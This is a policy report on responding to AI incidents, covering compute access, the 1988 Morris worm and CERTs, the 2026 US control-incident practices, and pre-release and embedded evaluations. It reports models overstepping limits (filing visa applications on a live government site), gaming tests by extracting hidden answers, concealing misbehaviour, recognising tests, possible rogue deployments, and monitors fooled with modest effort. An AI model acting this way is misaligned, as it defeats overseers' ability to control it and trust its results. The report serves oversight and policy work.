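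| | Covid-19 consortium, 2020 | NAIRR start-up project, 2026 | NAIRR research project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Up to 2 pages | Online form, optional extra page | Up to 3 pages |
| Review | Daily | Within 2 weeks | About once a month |
| Answer | Often the same day | Not stated separately | Within 3 months |
| Opening an account | Usually 1–2 days | Not stated separately | 1–3 weeks |

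A team making a full research request could therefore wait nearly four months before running anything. A shortage of processors is not the cause. Dahan and colleagues list about 1,360 of Nvidia's H100 AI processors, or chips built around them, on five publicly funded systems, and an investigation that needed 16 would use just over 1% of them.

Other NAIRR rules would hinder investigators. Teams must work at organisations based in the United States, which excludes evaluators in London, and they must make their results public. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies that donate access to their models. Every donor has a representative on the committee that matches projects to resources, so a team investigating one of those companies' models might have to describe its plans to that company. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their requests hidden from the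 private partners, and an investigator would be wise to do so.

In September 2026 the NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, with $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). The announcement lists no duties concerning emergencies. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out paying the centre to buy or run the computers that researchers use, so it cannot keep a reserve of its own. It could still negotiate for one with the centres that own those computers.

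An emergency route at NAIRR, or at the UK's AI Research Resource, would need few new machines. As with emergency grants, the operators could vet testing teams in advance and open their accounts at the same time. They would also need permission to interrupt other people's work, and a named person who can approve requests at the weekend. Brase and colleagues say that having such authorisations in place for government machines would have helped in 2020. Until a formal route exists, an evaluator's best hope of getting free public computing time is probably to call the director of a supercomputing centre that can give some away without a national review.

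### The price of a week's testing

Renting may be simpler. Suppose investigators want to test an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model fills about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A common AI processor has 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them provide 1,280, enough for the model and some of the text it is processing. Running them for a week takes 16 × 168 = 2,688 processor-hours, which would cost about $8,000 at $3 each.

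Fast Grants' smallest award, $10,000, would have covered it. If a second group checked the result on its own copy, the total would come to about $16,000, or little more than $32,000 at twice the hourly price. Salaries would probably cost more, since somebody has to get the model running, write the tests and read thousands of pages of output. Costs also rise quickly when investigators use commercial AI models to do the reading. The outside inquiry into the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of commercial AI this way.

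A week of testing can show how often a model misbehaves and under what conditions, but finding the cause may require retraining it. If investigators suspect a model learned to cheat because its training rewarded cheating on certain tasks, the most direct test is to retrain it without those tasks, keep everything else the same and see whether it still cheats. A run that occupied 2,000 processors for two months would use about 2.9 million processor-hours and cost $8.6 million at the same price. Investigators might save most of that by starting from a copy the developer stored just before the suspect stage of training.

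Even for an open-weight model, they would either way need the developer to share its training data, software and reward rules, or to run the experiment on its own machines. Outsiders can train a smaller model on their own data, and this may show that rewarding such tasks can teach a model to cheat, but it would not show whether that happened in the model that misbehaved.

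## Computer emergency response teams and their AI versions

Computer security has had standing emergency teams since 1988, when the Morris worm prompted their creation. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another without anybody's help. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote this one, and it began copying itself across the internet on the evening of 2 November. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research laboratories.

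The worm exploited a debugging feature in a mail program called sendmail and a programming error in fingerd, a utility for looking up a computer's users. It also guessed weak passwords, and it spread fast through local networks where administrators let machines log in to one another without a password. It deleted nothing, but it kept copying itself until infected machines could do little else. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, experts thought that a slightly different program could have erased files or stayed hidden for weeks.

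### Taking the worm apart

According to Cornell's logs, the worm was released at about 5 p.m. Eastern time, and people at Stanford University and the research organisation RAND noticed it at 9 p.m. By about 6 a.m. on Thursday, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted a repair for sendmail. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested the repair on one machine, and the worm got in again because the repair closed only one of the worm's routes. Berkeley posted a repair for fingerd late on Thursday night.

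Meanwhile, groups at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were decompiling the worm, turning its machine code back into something a programmer can read. MIT finished at 5 a.m. on Friday and Berkeley at 9 a.m., according to the chronology in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). MIT had therefore decompiled the whole program 36 hours after its release, doing most of the work in a single night. By Friday evening most sites had removed the worm.

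Nobody had assigned this work. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) describe their MIT group as a collection of students and network staff. Eichin took charge of dividing up the code because he had recently done similar work and had slept until late afternoon. Berkeley had help from Unix specialists who happened to be in town for a workshop. Government staff played only a small part.

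The groups could check ideas quickly when they had the right records. On Thursday night the MIT team found the address of a Berkeley computer inside the worm and thought that infected machines were reporting to it. A team member searched network traffic saved that morning and within two hours had found no sign of such messages. But MIT could not establish how the worm had first reached one of its workstations, because the machine meant to store the login records was down and another log had been cut short.

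Communication was much worse than the analysis. Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, and the Defense Communications Agency closed the links between the military and research networks for almost 24 hours. These steps slowed the worm, but they also slowed the repairs, which were travelling over the same network. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, so they could still exchange files.

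An anonymous message from Harvard University, sent at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, told people how to block the worm and correctly identified fingerd as one of the ways it spread. The message took more than a day to reach MIT. A Berkeley programmer worked out the fingerd attack at about 8 a.m. and emailed a colleague, who did not read the email until the crisis was over. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting fixes, had no Unix expert on site and could not tell who had written each one. When the MIT group phoned Berkeley before dawn on Friday to swap code, they struggled to convince the person who answered that they were not the attackers.

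The best-known estimate of the worm's spread, 6,000 infected machines, was also a guess. On Thursday evening two MIT officials told a television crew that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the institute's 2,000 machines, and reporters applied that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who later questioned users thought the true figure was between 1,000 and 3,000.

### Five staff and a hundred specialists

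On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators to review the attack. They agreed on 11 recommendations, including a coordination centre available 24 hours a day, a response team arranged in advance, a telephone system for sending out repairs if the network failed, and a way to check that repairs were genuine. Eichin and Rochlis, who were there, thought the proposals sounded good but doubted they would be effective. They also noticed that no software vendors had taken part.

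In mid-November, about two weeks after the worm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) acted on the first recommendations by setting up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It had a five-person coordination centre and more than 100 outside specialists who agreed to be on call for problems in their fields. DARPA expected to pay for the team for three to five years, until users valued it enough to find other funding.

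The team had no power to order anyone to do anything. GAO saw this as a gap and recommended that a group of federal agencies set policy for the whole internet. But the lack of authority probably also helped the team, since a company could report an embarrassing flaw to it without handing evidence to a regulator.

CERTs have since settled into a routine. Anyone who discovers an attack or a flaw needs a known contact who will respond at any hour (participants at the 1988 meeting thought a pager would be enough at night). The team sorts the reports by urgency and identifies those that describe the same attack. It then warns the software's maker and other trusted teams in confidence, marking each message with a colour label that shows how far recipients may share it, from red (only the people addressed) to clear (anyone). When a repair is ready, or a deadline has passed, the team publishes an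 advisory that describes the flaw and how to deal with it. The Carnegie Mellon team's usual deadline became 45 days.

DARPA regarded the team as a prototype, and the Department of Energy began setting up its own in February 1989. Such teams help one another most when their members already know each other, which would have made the phone call between MIT and Berkeley less awkward. Brock (2000), a GAO director, told a Senate subcommittee in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the ILOVEYOU virus had shown that alerts and coordination still needed to improve, much as GAO had said after the worm.

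### How long to keep a flaw secret

The main criticism of CERTs is that they keep flaws secret for too long. Critics argue that attackers may already know about a flaw, so secrecy mostly keeps it from defenders and lets the software's maker delay the repair. More than a month after the 1988 worm, several makers had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the two flaws it had used. Some preferred to wait for their next software release, which could take six to nine months. One company told GAO that a single repair meant preparing about 12 versions for different machines and testing each one, and that distribution could cost millions of dollars.

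The reply is that a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Berkeley released a fix for a flaw in a file-transfer program in October 1988. In November and December, intruders used that flaw to break into several sites, including Livermore and the Mitre Corporation, a research contractor. Mitre had fixed many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found. Livermore had fixed the machines that ran Berkeley's software and was waiting for another supplier's fix for the rest.

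The case partly supports both sides, because either earlier secrecy or a faster vendor might have protected Livermore. A deadline is a reasonable compromise because it gives the vendor time to prepare a repair and gives users some assurance that they will hear about the flaw even if the repair is not finished.

Investigators can also publish some details and withhold others. The MIT group explained how the worm worked but kept its decompiled code private, because somebody could have made that code destructive by adding a line or two. Writing a new worm from a description would take far more skill. The National Computer Security Center judged the risk less well. When a Purdue University researcher made a cruder listing of the worm's instructions available, the center had calls made all the way up to the university's president to get it removed. Eichin and Rochlis thought this was pointless,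 since any infected site could produce the same listing in moments. Deciding what is safe to publish after an AI incident would also take technical judgement.

### When the faulty program is an AI model

Carnegie Mellon set up a team for AI security incidents in 2023. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a centre where companies could share information about AI threats, and for existing emergency procedures to cover AI. The plan gave much of the second task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the guidance American incident responders commonly follow. NIST was to work with industry on standards and equipment, such as "fly-away kits" that responders can carry to the site of an incident.

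In May 2026 NIST's work on AI incident management was still at an early stage. Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two separate lines of work in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a NIST workshop. One deals with attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data or hiding instructions in a document it will read. The other deals with harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction.

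The CERT routine suits attacks on AI fairly well, because responders need to shut out an intruder, often repair a flaw in ordinary software, and warn other companies that use the same software. It also suits part of the response when a model breaks into somebody else's computers, because the owners need to hear about the flaw and repair it.

The routine works less well when the model itself is the problem. A software repair changes known lines of code. Berkeley's first repair for sendmail removed the debugging command, and any competent administrator could install it and see that it worked. Developers can't remove an unwanted behaviour from a language model by deleting a line of code. They can block certain requests, take away some of the model's tools or train it further, but they will struggle to show that the behaviour is gone.

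Access to the evidence is also very different. Every infected site in 1988 had a copy of the worm, so two universities could take it apart on the same night and compare results without anybody's permission. After an incident inside an AI company, a CERT could have no evidence to study, even with 100 specialists on call.

The cause of an AI incident is also harder to find. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, Brennen (2026) warns that understanding an AI failure can take weeks. Brennen therefore wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before it is used, so that responders know what to do with the system during the investigation. A response policy should also cover how to reproduce the incident, how to handle evidence, and when to keep watching a faulty system instead of stopping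 it. MIT and an Army laboratory faced a similar situation in 1988, when each set up an isolated machine to observe the worm. MIT could not get its machine infected until it had partly decompiled the worm, and the Army laboratory waited until Saturday.

An earlier analysis from In-Q-Tel counted 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker, so a team that looked only for intruders would have missed nearly all of them. The incidents were collected from press coverage and predate today's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. The share could be quite different now.

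Responders have raised similar problems with the standard guidance. In the programme for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul, who manages Amazon Web Services' team for customers' security incidents, says responders need to rethink every phase, from preparation to the review afterwards. The definition of an incident is also a problem. US law defines a cybersecurity incident partly as something that endangers information or computers "without lawful authority", but an AI agent may have full permission to use a company's systems and still do damage. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions do not fit this case.

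Other organisations that wrote to NIST asked for the kind of shared infrastructure that computer security already has. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public catalogue of AI flaws, like the one that gives each known software flaw its own number. The Agentic Futures Initiative wanted companies to exchange warnings through the information-sharing centres that many industries already run.

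Specialists generally agree that sharing information about incidents matters. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and research. It ranked second in importance among the priorities they discussed, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Playbooks for responding to incidents ranked third in cost-effectiveness. The exact order means little, because the group was small and its members mostly work on AI security, and some of the authors work for companies that sell related services.

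### The federal practices of October 2026

The US government moved faster in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to a live State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that within days the task force held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

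The next day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST's AI testing centre published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. CISA helps defend civilian networks, and the NIST centre had recently changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI.

| Stage | Recommended practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and procedures ready for an incident |
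| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting the activity and shutting it down |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) also supplies the missing definition of a "control incident", in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and that breaks the limits its operator set. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat that as an instruction and do not regard the agent as the main cause. They separately define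 near misses as events that present an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident.

This definition covers much more than New York's law, under which a model's escape from a test will often go unreported if it harms nobody, but it belongs to the voluntary scheme. It also does not cover capability jumps, which may involve no disobedience. A press statement from the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which could lead a developer to think that a breakout confined to its own servers does not count.

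The agencies advise developers to prepare for agents that frequently find and exploit security weaknesses, and to restrict any channel through which an agent could copy its model's parameters. Developers should also rehearse their response, give outsiders a way to report problems and work with independent auditors. The agencies recommend scoring incidents by severity too, but they list severity scores as a topic for future work, so two developers could rate the same event quite differently.

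Hoefer reports that the agencies want developers to preserve records, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and write up the lessons. They also want logs that are hard to tamper with. Such logs are worth setting up in advance, since MIT's logs were incomplete in 1988 and an AI agent may have had access to the machine that stored the record of its actions.

Developers can send reports of incidents and near misses to all three government agencies. Hoefer argues that a collection of reports can reveal patterns that a single odd event cannot, such as which safeguards keep failing and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. That seems right, but enough reports would take a while to accumulate, and somebody would have to compare them. The collection would not help much with the first incident of a new kind.

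Companies may also be reluctant to write candid reports. A good report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Members of the 1988 meeting similarly wanted legal protection for anyone who published a repair in good faith and made things worse. Reporting to the first CERT carried less legal risk because it had no enforcement powers. Michael will have to decide whether companies reporting to the government get any comparable protection. Without it, their lawyers will probably shorten the reports.

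The United States still lacks the single known contact that people wanted in 1988. A developer in California could soon get questions about the same event from a state office, three federal agencies and Michael's new process. Nobody should have to work out which of them to call first during an emergency.

### Who would read the reports

The agencies also need people to act on what they receive. CISA lost roughly a thousand employees in 2025, close to a third of its workforce. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now for collective action on AI to work. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, made a broader version of this argument to two House subcommittees. The testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), urged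 Congress to "shore up our institutions" against cyberattacks that use AI.

CISA's record with ordinary cyberattacks gives some reason for concern. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed detailed rules two years later (Inside Privacy, *CISA Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, 2024). In late September 2026, four and a half years after the law passed, companies were still waiting for the final rules, and the 72-hour deadline was not yet in force. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) found that key details were uncertain.

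The agency has been trying to use its remaining staff better. In November 2026 it revised its incident form to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The same week, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* on new internal guidance covering what senior officials need to know about major risks and CISA's ability to respond. Both changes should help with triage, but neither gives the agency more people who can read an AI agent's transcript and judge whether the developer has interpreted it correctly.

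CISA might not need many such people. The first CERT managed with five because it could call on more than 100 specialists elsewhere, and volunteers had dealt with the worm. The agencies could build a similar list of outside AI experts for very little money. Getting developers to agree in advance to let these experts see the transcripts would be harder, and the voluntary practices leave that decision to each developer.

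## Testing windows before a model is released

Pre-deployment testing already gives outside experts a fairly regular chance to study a new model before the public can use it. The developer gives an evaluator access to the model for a few days or weeks. If the evaluator finds a capability jump during this window, officials and defenders can start preparing early.

Much of the published testing comes from three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, and its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let CAISI test their models since 2024, and other leading developers joined them later, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. METR is an American nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, especially AI research and development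 (R&D).

### From the agreement to the report

The agreement made before a test also determines how much the evaluator can say afterwards. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models, according to its page on risk assessments.

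The developer then supplies a version of the model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Evaluators often get an earlier version because the developer is still training the model when the window opens, so the released model may differ from the one they tested.

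The tasks also have to be hard enough that the model fails some of them. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's ability quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. It would have needed to write more hard tasks, which is difficult in a short window.

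Evaluators also try to draw out the model's best performance. A model may fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as when the software connecting it to its tools mishandles a command. Evaluators therefore read the transcripts, fix whatever went wrong and run the task again. To help with this, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own version of that software.

Finally, the evaluator writes a report. For several of Anthropic's models, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary then appeared in the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. This arrangement gave Anthropic more control over the text than a right to remove secrets would have, even if Anthropic edited it only lightly.

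### Why a short test gives a lower limit

If a model completes a task without cheating, the evaluators know it can do that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have run out of time to fix the set-up. Suppose a model can complete eight out of ten tasks, but technical faults spoil four of those eight, so it first scores four. If the evaluators repair two of the faults before the testing window closes, they will report six, and readers cannot tell that the model can complete eight. Six is a lower limit on its ability, since more time would have raised the score.

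In 2024, METR had access to OpenAI's o1-preview for six days and could not say with confidence how capable it was. Small changes to the software around the model improved its results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

Cheating complicates matters, because some apparent successes are false. METR measures models by their "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

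| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and even its more ordinary results are imprecise. For example, it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

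METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In September METR (2026) relied even more on the developer when it assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Its main evidence was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and it used its own tests as supporting evidence.

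That is a sensible way to use ten working days, but it makes the outside assessment depend on the company's account of its own model. The trend is also weak evidence about a capability jump, the case that matters most for a rapid response, because a jump is by definition a departure from the trend.

### How many days evaluators get

Most of the figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked. The figures for June and September 2026 come from METR's summaries.

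| Release | Model | Evaluator | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Outside testers recruited by OpenAI | About 75 days before release, inferred from the dates |
| September 2024 | o1-mini and o1-preview | METR | 12 and 6 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 7 days |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
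| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | About 21 days; access began 28 days before release |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Under 7 days |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | About 14 days |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; about 7 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; about 7 days |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
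| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 working days |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 working days |

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers from several months to days. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had discovered some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

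The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most serious risks. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard suggests the same minimum for substantially new systems. Among the tests since GPT-4o with a published duration, only GPT-5's came close to 20 working days. METR's test in September 2026 lasted ten working days, and AISI's test of Opus 4.6 lasted three. The comparison is rough because many developers do not publish the length of their tests, and a count of days does not show how many people were working.

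Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo's decision gave the public less information about the model, but a clean result after a few rushed days could have been misleading.

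A quick test can still be useful. Evaluators with tasks ready to run may see within a few days that a model is much better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, for example. AISI has done much of this testing for hacking ability. Officials could act on such a warning while the evaluators continued testing. But the evaluators can't show in those few days that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

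The delay between a finding and its publication also matters. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but published their reports about four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's. METR (2026) had written down its observations on Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 by 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. METR considered the model a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to check. If METR had found something more alarming, other developers and the public would have needed to hear about it well before November. An agreement should therefore specify whom the evaluator may warn before release, and how soon.

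Readers also need to know what a test covered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* mentions METR's testing shortly before describing the model's excellent results on Anthropic's own behavioural audit. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably behaves as its developer intends.

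### The June 2026 order and a 19-day withdrawal

The US government has tried to make early access more regular. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that told federal agencies to strengthen their cybersecurity and set up a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models, according to *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026). Developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

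Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, so a developer that gave the full period would only just meet the European recommendation. The order explicitly does not create a licensing system. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that creating one lawfully would have required a new law or an existing legal power, which the order did not invoke.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, describes the move as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the move was apparently triggered by a report from Amazon of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The government had not used a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for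 when a model is too dangerous.

METR published its summary of Mythos 5 three days before the withdrawal. It considered the model roughly in line with the existing trend and unlikely to automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably. The summary did little to settle the dispute, because METR had measured the model's abilities, while Amazon's report apparently concerned the model's safeguards.

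Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. It is unclear what anyone tested in the 19 days before that, who did the testing, or whether a test result led to the decision. Nineteen days is longer than most of the windows in the table, so CAISI or an outside evaluator had time to reproduce the jailbreak, measure how much dangerous help it unlocked beyond what other public models offered, and check whether Anthropic's repair worked. Without a short public summary of those three results, other developers could not know what their own models had to pass.

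The legal basis was weak too. An essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a strained fit. In principle, the department could have added the models themselves to its list of controlled items, but the category for model parameters would have come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

OpenAI faced similar pressure within two weeks. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). METR published its GPT-5.6 Sol results the same day.

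The administration reportedly completed the details of its voluntary framework in early August but kept them secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed basic matters that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI might lose its early access to American models, and each government would lose a check on the other's findings.

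Choosing which models to cover is difficult even with good information. Governments like to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, because they can measure that amount in advance. Tech Policy Press objects that developers can stay under the threshold, or change what a model can do through further training that doesn't cross it. It recommends using computing power only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reports. That seems right for capability jumps, since extra training that uses little computing power could cause one.

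### Models in use before release

A longer window would not address every risk. In January 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous before release. Someone could steal a model, or it could do damage while the developer's own staff were using it. A test a few weeks before release may come months too late to prevent either.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) builds on that argument. Apollo points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An evaluator cannot inspect these procedures by sending questions to the finished product. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and that testing the final version could not have caught problems like it.

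GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behaviour and that OpenAI had reported it. If a later model appeared better behaved, METR would have to consider whether it had just learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-deployment test cannot settle this question, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

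METR had tried a different approach earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR did the assessment between 16 February and 16 March and published it on 19 May. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

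Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. The researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, much as they can read a model's chain of thought. METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than tests tied to each release.

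### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face incident alarmed the field. Anthropic began with a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced assessments by METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

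| Evaluator and host | Team and duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, ongoing | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model design |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
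| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Sizov (2026), writing for a Ukrainian technology site, describes the Anthropic terms in the most detail. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

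OpenAI's terms are stricter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for Apollo's team, including whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's control. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If employees who are not on an approved list contact the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

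Transluce, a nonprofit, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. METR seems to have the most useful assignment, which is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model is trained by rewarding successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

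Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a more practical criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. Employees can tell an evaluator what it has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

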